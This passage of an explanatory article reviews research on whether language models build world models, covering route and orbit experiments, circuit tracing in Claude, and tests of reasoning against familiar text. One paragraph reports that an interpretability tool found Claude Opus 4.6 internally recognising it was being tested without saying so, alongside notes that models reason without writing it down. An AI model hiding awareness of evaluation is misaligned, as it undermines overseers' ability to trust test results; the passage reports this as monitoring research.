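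The main test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation that is valid after one route is also valid after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The researchers sampled up to 30 continuations after one route and counted a failure if the model gave any turn in them a probability below 1 percent after the other route. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows percentages.

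| Training routes | Location read by probe | Same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The probe identified the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time in all three models, but the models often failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. The shortest training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1 percent chance of a detour at each token should affect about a third of trips. About a third of trips failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

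Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. The map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the impossible streets.

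The detour test is difficult for the first two models because their training routes contained no wrong turns to recover from. The random-walk model was trained on routes with every kind of turn, and it performed well even when half its turns were replaced. Its map was incoherent by the stricter test but good enough for most detours.

### Orbits without Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above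 0.9999.

They then trained the model further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. If it already represented the masses and distances in Newton's law, this should have been easy to learn. But its predicted forces were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit these predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. On five samples of simulated solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them sensible. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the program was instead given predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law on all five samples.

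This comparison somewhat favors the simple method. A light planet's path hardly depends on its mass, so the transformer couldn't have inferred that mass from positions. The researchers partly compensated for this by including two force values from each test system in the extra training. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass didn't matter, and the transformer still did badly.

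They got a similar result with Othello. When they trained a model to output the board, its boards were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. They concluded that such models recover "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which measured only legal moves. Training on moves also helped the transformer learn to report which color had more discs. It reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the same network without that training.

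In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the orbit failure to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that the models would learn to tolerate their own errors.

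What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. With two, the results were reversed, and the force reached 0.999. A standard approximation in physics explains why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

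A model given only two positions must calculate the acceleration, and therefore the force, to predict the next one. A model given a long record can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The models with longer records made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Lower loss therefore favored Kepler's description over Newton's. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not repeat the test of learning forces from a few examples.

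### The same objective with different data

Li and colleagues had also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 games from human championships. Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran their same-place test on both copies, using different openings that lead to the same board. The copy trained on random games scored 98 percent, and the championship copy scored 0. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of each copy's moves with random legal ones, the random-games copy still completed 99 percent of games legally, while the championship copy completed only 66 percent. The two copies had the same architecture and training objective, so the difference must come from the training games.

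The championship copy was trained on far fewer games, but the taxi results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. The model trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and did no better on the same-place test. Expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can predict them well with rules of thumb that fail elsewhere. Random play covers more of what the rules allow, so a model trained on it makes more errors if it relies on such rules of thumb.

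These experiments refute both the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics and the claim that accurate prediction guarantees a coherent world model. They can't show which of these a model like GPT-3 learned. It could have a coherent model of one subject and disconnected shortcuts for another, because its training text covers some subjects in many different ways and others mostly through finished, correct examples.

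## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers can study a large language model directly by taking a single prompt and tracing which parts of the network's activity led to the next token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Features and circuits

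A network's neurons, which each output one number, are the obvious parts to examine, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the small networks that process each position separately in a transformer. In its simplest form, it takes the same input h as one of those small networks and calculates

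z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here z is a long list of numbers, one for each feature, and f is a simple function. Training adjusts the other quantities so that the output is close to the original while nearly all the numbers in z are zero. The few active features often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas or rhyming words. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They found the persona features in GPT-4o with a similar method.

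Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features across all of Claude's layers. For each prompt, they copied Claude's attention weights and added error terms to correct the transcoder's mistakes. They could then calculate how much each feature directly raised or lowered every later feature, and draw the strongest effects as a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.

The graph describes the imitation of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Researchers tested it by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in Claude itself and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results.

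### A state and its capital

Claude continues the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed two steps rather than recall of a similar, memorized sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped the Texas step was active at the same time.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so a memorized sentence can't explain that answer.

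The researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they had labeled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. Word counts couldn't transfer this way between languages with different words. The answer changed only when the replacement features were about four times as active as normal, which is well outside the network's usual range.

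### Two paths to a sum

Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nothing in the graph matched that description. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. Claude's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how the method works.

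The last-digit path depends on a memorized table of one-digit sums, like the one children learn. Claude also uses this table when no sum is written. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

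It isn't clear how typical this method is of large models. Lindsey and colleagues cite two other studies of arithmetic in language models. Nikankin and colleagues describe it as a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the rotation method that small networks use for addition on a clock. A model could well use both heuristics and rotation.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

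Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

These features affected the whole line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). Adding features for "green" made Claude write a line that ended in "green", but only if the researchers added them at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" produced the chosen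 ending 70 percent of the time. The new endings often ruined the rhyme, as when Claude followed a line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it chose.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in two parts. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent "accountant".

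The two smallest models always predicted "a", and only the largest predicted "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. In the larger models, features for the upcoming noun were active before the article. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Strengthening random features did not make it more likely. This plan is very short, but it shows how predicting the next token can require predicting the one after it too.

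The Qwen3 models did much less planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features for the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the first line for the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. These models normally rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

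That result alone doesn't show that the models wrote toward the new rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats a predictable change in the last word as evidence of forward planning, but a model that finds the rhyme only when it reaches the last word would produce the same change. Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, and had the models supply it while still steering them toward the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme no more often after the altered lines than after the original ones, so the earlier words in the altered lines had not prepared for it. The 14-billion-parameter model did sometimes plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

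Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break in a couplet. To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

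In Gemma, five attention heads (single attention computations within a layer) carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Ma and Rui also measured only the sound of the last word, so Gemma may have carried a rhyme forward without choosing a word or preparing for it. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than overall word frequencies did.

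Since Llama is the larger model, size alone doesn't explain which models move the rhyme forward. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of lowering the loss. They also point to teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for the failure on star-shaped graphs. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, it is still given the correct "an" from the text, which makes the noun easy to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might encourage more planning, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

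### Where to break a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed line width. A line break is a token, so predicting one is ordinary next-token prediction, but the tokens don't come labeled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. Scott Alexander cited this work in Astral Codex Ten and added that nobody could have discovered the method by asking Claude about it.

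Researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude gave high probability to line breaks in the right places. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". With its space and period, the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and Claude predicts a line break. This prediction requires the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word Claude hasn't written yet.

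In its first two layers, Claude counts the characters since the previous line break. Several attention heads attend to the break while it is only a few tokens back, then spread their attention over recent tokens, so the attention still on the break indicates how many tokens have passed. The heads in effect multiply that number by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

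The researchers averaged Claude's activity for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. Ten features covered overlapping stretches of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. Removing the six dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average for another count could change whether Claude broke the line.

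A curve lets attention compare the count, used as the query, with the line width, used as the key. If both were single numbers, their product would grow as either grew, whether or not they matched. For two arrows of length 1 on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they point the same way. The same principle applies to Claude's curve, which is more complicated than a circle because it has to keep 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish.

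Claude represents the width of each line at the line break that ends it. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to the curve for the width, so that the two match best when the count is slightly smaller than the width. With an offset of 5, a count of 45 would match a width of 50, and a count of 75 would match a width of 80, so one rotation works for every width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Claude combines several heads with different offsets.

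Late in the network, Claude represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one position where the line breaks and one where it doesn't, a simple version of this boundary ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time.

The researchers also used this account to find an input that should fool Claude. In listings of changes to computer code, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a place to count from. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it and Claude failed to predict the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols used in code.

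The line-break study is stronger evidence against the process claim than the rhymes, because it explains more of the steps and models can learn the skill without later training. Gurnee and colleagues note that even a base model with 70 million parameters learns to predict breaks in fixed-width text. However, they did not work out how Claude combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words of several tokens.

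Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the study with four open models and found that size alone didn't determine how well a model placed line breaks. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three small models on four other tasks, such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found such curves when a token itself gave the quantity. When a model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from the meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The tidy curves found for line-breaking may therefore be unusual, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that they reflect how well Claude does the task.

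### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only those successes. They call the published cases existence proofs and admit that the sample is biased. Tidy mechanisms are easier to recognize than messy ones, so these cases probably make Claude look more orderly than it is.

Even a correct answer can come partly from a structured calculation and partly from word association. When Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, one path inside the model goes from Jordan to basketball, while another goes from the word "sport" to sports in general and also makes "basketball" more likely. The second path is close to what critics mean by autocomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt.

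The graphs also treat Claude's attention weights as fixed, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. In the French version of the "small" prompt, the step from the idea of an opposite to "large" seems to work by changing attention, and the graph doesn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues analyzed attention separately, which is one reason their account is fuller.

These methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that neuroscientists once showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion. They report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Comparisons with random features or random directions guard against this better than a convincing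 graph does, and both Hanna and Ameisen's study and that of Gurnee and colleagues included them. It is also hard to see how altering a meaningless pattern would change a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

No one has come close to a complete account of a large model. Lindsey and colleagues concluded in 2025 that faithfully describing how a model produces even simple answers seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph." Gurnee and colleagues had a related problem, which they call a complexity tax. Their features broke one smooth curve into many pieces, and finding the simpler description took a lot of manual work.

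Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models fully, which has proved difficult, and toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability".

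*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a vector of this activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the vector from the description, with higher rewards for better reconstructions. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. However, the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, and a description of what a vector contains doesn't show how the network calculated it. Lindsey considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

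Cammarata's October 2026 working hypothesis, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the need for replacement features. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99 percent of them did. He says researchers can now also understand most neurons in language models, including the largest. If he is right, they can trace circuits in the network itself and avoid the errors that come from studying an imitation of it, though they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

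## Tests that separate reasoning from familiar text

Tracing circuits takes a lot of work for each prompt and requires access to the model's internals. Researchers can also learn about a model's methods by sending it questions and studying the pattern of its mistakes. If a model only reproduces familiar text, it should do better when the task or the answer is common in its training text, even where one method solves every case. A model that reliably applies the method should do equally well on all of them.

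Comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare cases can test reasoning only if the same method solves both. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 knew the birth dates of 99 percent of the public figures mentioned most often online, but only 23 percent of those mentioned least often. The theory of hallucination predicts this gap, but the gap is not evidence about reasoning, because a birth date can't be worked out. A simple cipher is a better test, because one rule decodes every message.

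### Ciphers and counting

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 the shift, showed it an example, and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site. It got 82 percent right with a shift of 1, 76 percent with 3 and 51 percent with 13. These are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. With every other shift it got less than 3 percent right, including a shift of 2, which takes less counting than a shift of 3.

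In a second experiment, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the messages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51 percent on ordinary sentences to 13 percent on jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues explain this with a rule of probability:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the letters, and the second measures how common the message is. If the decoding is exact, only one message fits and the second factor makes no difference. If it is slightly unreliable, several messages fit to some degree, and the second factor raises the probability of the common ones. Suppose a sentence ends in "a bridge of their owl". The letters might fit "owl" 50 times better than "own", but if "own" is 10,000 times more likely after "their", it is 200 times more likely overall.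 GPT-4 did write "own" here. When the researchers planted one odd word in each sentence, GPT-4 restored the ordinary word more often than it gave the odd one, which was the correct answer.

The size of the errors suggests that GPT-4 had a working but unreliable method for the common cipher, a shift of 13. Its answers to ordinary sentences in that cipher needed about three single-letter corrections on average. With a shift of 10, they needed 68, and some of the answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

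With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters. GPT-4 still got 51 percent right when the result was English and only 21 percent when it was cipher text. Since the operation is the same in both cases, the difference must come from something else, such as the rarity of cipher text.

To test counting, the researchers gave GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 letters or words. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears on the web (a rank correlation of 0.84 for words and 0.88 for letters) than with the number's size (0.70 and 0.76). Small numbers are also more common, so the researchers compared common numbers with rarer ones at most two away. GPT-4 was still much more accurate on the common ones.

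The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on pairs of similar tasks.

| Task | One version | GPT-4 | Other version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 13 | 51 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Forming an acronym | First letters | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Applying a formula | 9/5 × number + 32 | 33 | 7/5 × number + 31 | 0 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80 | Reverse alphabetical | 32 |
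| Sorting numbers | Descending | 80 | Ascending | 82 |

The version on the left is much more common in the first four rows. (The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) Sorting numbers is a control because the two orders appear about equally often in web text. GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-4 would often fail, and they mostly asked for an answer without written steps. They don't claim that GPT-4 was incapable of the harder versions. When they asked for steps in the cipher task, decoding improved considerably, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 remained easier than neighboring shifts.

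### The same tests on a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version some of the same tasks. It did far better than GPT-4 on the rare variants. It scored 100 percent on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9 percent on those made from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 percent.

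Differences can be hard to see when scores are that close to 100 percent, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", it was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded unlikely sentences more accurately with a shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used more hidden reasoning tokens on the rarer version of a task. For example, it used far more to form acronyms from words' second letters than from their first letters.

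The effect of likely answers was more persistent. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 92 percent for the most likely sentences to 47 percent for the least likely. This 45-point gap was larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was much more accurate at both ends. Training with rewards had made the method more reliable but had not removed the bias toward likely sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this bias could affect the model while it writes its reasoning, or when it chooses among several lines of reasoning and favors the one with the most plausible answer.

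### Changing the rules

Another approach is to take a familiar task and change one of its assumptions. For example, Python numbers the items in a list from 0. A tester can tell a model to assume that the numbering starts from 1, then ask what a program prints. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), Wu and colleagues compared normal and altered versions of 11 such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), using GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2.

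The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not they wrote out their steps. A separate check found that GPT-4 usually understood the new assumption, so misunderstanding doesn't account for most of its drop. But the models mostly did better than chance even on the altered tasks, which they could not have done by reciting the usual answers. The results fit a mixture of general skill and habits tied to the normal version. An experienced Python programmer might also make mistakes if lists started at 1, even though she understands lists.

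### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt made little difference.

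Critics replied that the largest puzzles tested output length instead of reasoning. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks, and the full list would not fit within the models' output limits. But models could write a short program that printed the moves. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because no sequence of crossings obeys the rules with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Models failed these puzzles whatever they answered.

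The second objection is decisive for those puzzles. The first applies only to the tallest towers, and the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would easily fit in their output. Small errors could explain those failures. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish 7 disks in 88 percent of attempts, 10 disks in 36 percent and 13 disks in 0.03 percent. A sudden collapse therefore shows that a model can't reliably carry out a long solution, but not that it lacks the method.

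In the same paper, a Claude model made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. Apple's researchers suspected that the river puzzle was rarer on the web. That may be part of the reason, but the river crossing also requires a search for moves that don't lead to a dead end, while a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

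### Elementary questions in 2026

All these scores are now out of date. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Many of the questions resemble the older tasks, such as manipulating symbols by rule, reversing strings, sorting and counting. Others use pictures. The questions come in groups of four that share the same logic but differ in names, order or details. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from a panel had failed, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had chosen the questions.

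The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct and then, as a stricter measure for each type of task, the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each.

| Model | Single attempts | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
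| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 46.5 | 17.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In 2023, GPT-4 could hardly form an acronym from the second letters of words. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never fails the symbol tasks, even when it has to succeed 16 times in a row. About 73 percent of all wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Success on the text tasks still depends on working through the steps. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score for mathematics and symbols fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while its vision score fell by only 3 points.

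Kelly and colleagues did not vary how common the correct answers were, so their results don't show whether the best models' remaining errors follow frequency. The recent evidence on that comes from smaller models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but each model consistently favored some over others. This measures the second factor in McCoy's formula fairly directly, but it doesn't show how much that factor matters when the evidence is good, since any system forced to guess may favor some answers.

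Training frequency also affects how models judge popularity. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models whose training text is fully public on 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. The models' popularity judgments followed the number of mentions in that text more closely than they followed Wikipedia page views. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shared words can mislead both base models and models trained to follow instructions, and suggests that post-training may not fully remove such shortcuts.

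### Invented languages

The tests described so far look for signs of familiar text in a model's errors. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked instead for correct answers that familiar text would make unlikely. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 replies per task from each model. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

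The first set of tasks separated using a word from seeing it. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second asked for the same but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. A third described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The rare pairs made up 57 percent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story with the third prompt, 0.2 percent with the second and none with the first. If seeing the pairs were enough to make the model write them, the second and third results would have been similar. OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. Llama's stories contained almost no rare pairs with either the second or third prompt, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

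In the second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a text and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. Related verbs normally appear near each other in text, so this change went against a strong statistical tendency.

In the third set, the models translated between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future in the first system. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying the endings would get every tense wrong. The task combined about 15 such rules, and all the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. A harder version had about 17 rules and an answer made mostly of numbers and punctuation, with no characters from the prompt. On a similarity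 scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning typically scored 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.06, Qwen without written reasoning did no better, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. Qwen's occasional exact translations are therefore hard to explain as memory or word association, and they are the study's strongest result.

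Some of the other results are weaker than they look. In the first translation task, the answer shares characters with the prompt, so a model could easily beat random strings by copying some of them. Most of the models failed the harder version, which rules this out. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that their results refute the strong parrot view even for base models. But the only base model in the study gave the weakest evidence, so the results are better evidence about models with further training than about what a model can learn from prediction alone. The study is the first part of a larger project, and a copying mistake left one story task with fewer prompt variations than planned.

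The study also refutes only a narrow claim, the strong parrot view, which holds that associations between tokens and surface patterns of grammar explain everything a model does. A critic could accept that models follow new rules in short texts and still doubt that they understand the world those texts describe.

### Letters, riddles and other odd errors

People often cite simple mistakes, most famously miscounted letters, as proof that a model can't reason. Models receive tokens instead of letters, but that can't fully explain the miscounting. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, it spelled 99.9 percent correctly. It had the information about the letters, but to count them it also has to retrieve the spelling and keep a tally, often without writing anything down. That is probably why spelling the word out helped DeepSeek-R1.

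If tokens are the main problem, spelling the word with spaces between the letters should help. If habit is the main problem, the wrong answers should tend to be common ones, like GPT-4's answer of 30 for a list of 29. A model that has no method for counting should keep failing even with the letters separated and plenty of space to write out its steps. Results often fit two of these explanations. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 percent of the time when they were written as digits, 39 percent as ordinary words and 17 percent in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Alternating capitals split words into unusual tokens and are also rare in text, so either tokens or habit could explain the lowest score.

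Altered riddles are better evidence of habit. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If a new version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model may still answer "his mother". In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning has made the parrot label obsolete, but that models remain brittle because they lack common sense and experience of the world. A problem that resembles a familiar one can lead them to the familiar answer.

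Such mistakes have become rare. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8 percent of wrong answers, or less than 1 percent of all answers, solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A language model classified the errors, so these figures are approximate. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a group of four related questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A model without the relevant skill would probably fail more of them.

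Some errors happen after the reasoning is finished. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Scoring only the final answer would suggest that the model couldn't carry out the procedure.

A model's rating of a question's difficulty does not reliably predict whether it will answer correctly. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty, from 1 to 10, of 15 counting, word-swapping and cipher questions that it had just got wrong. It rated all of them 1.

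### Familiar answers in people

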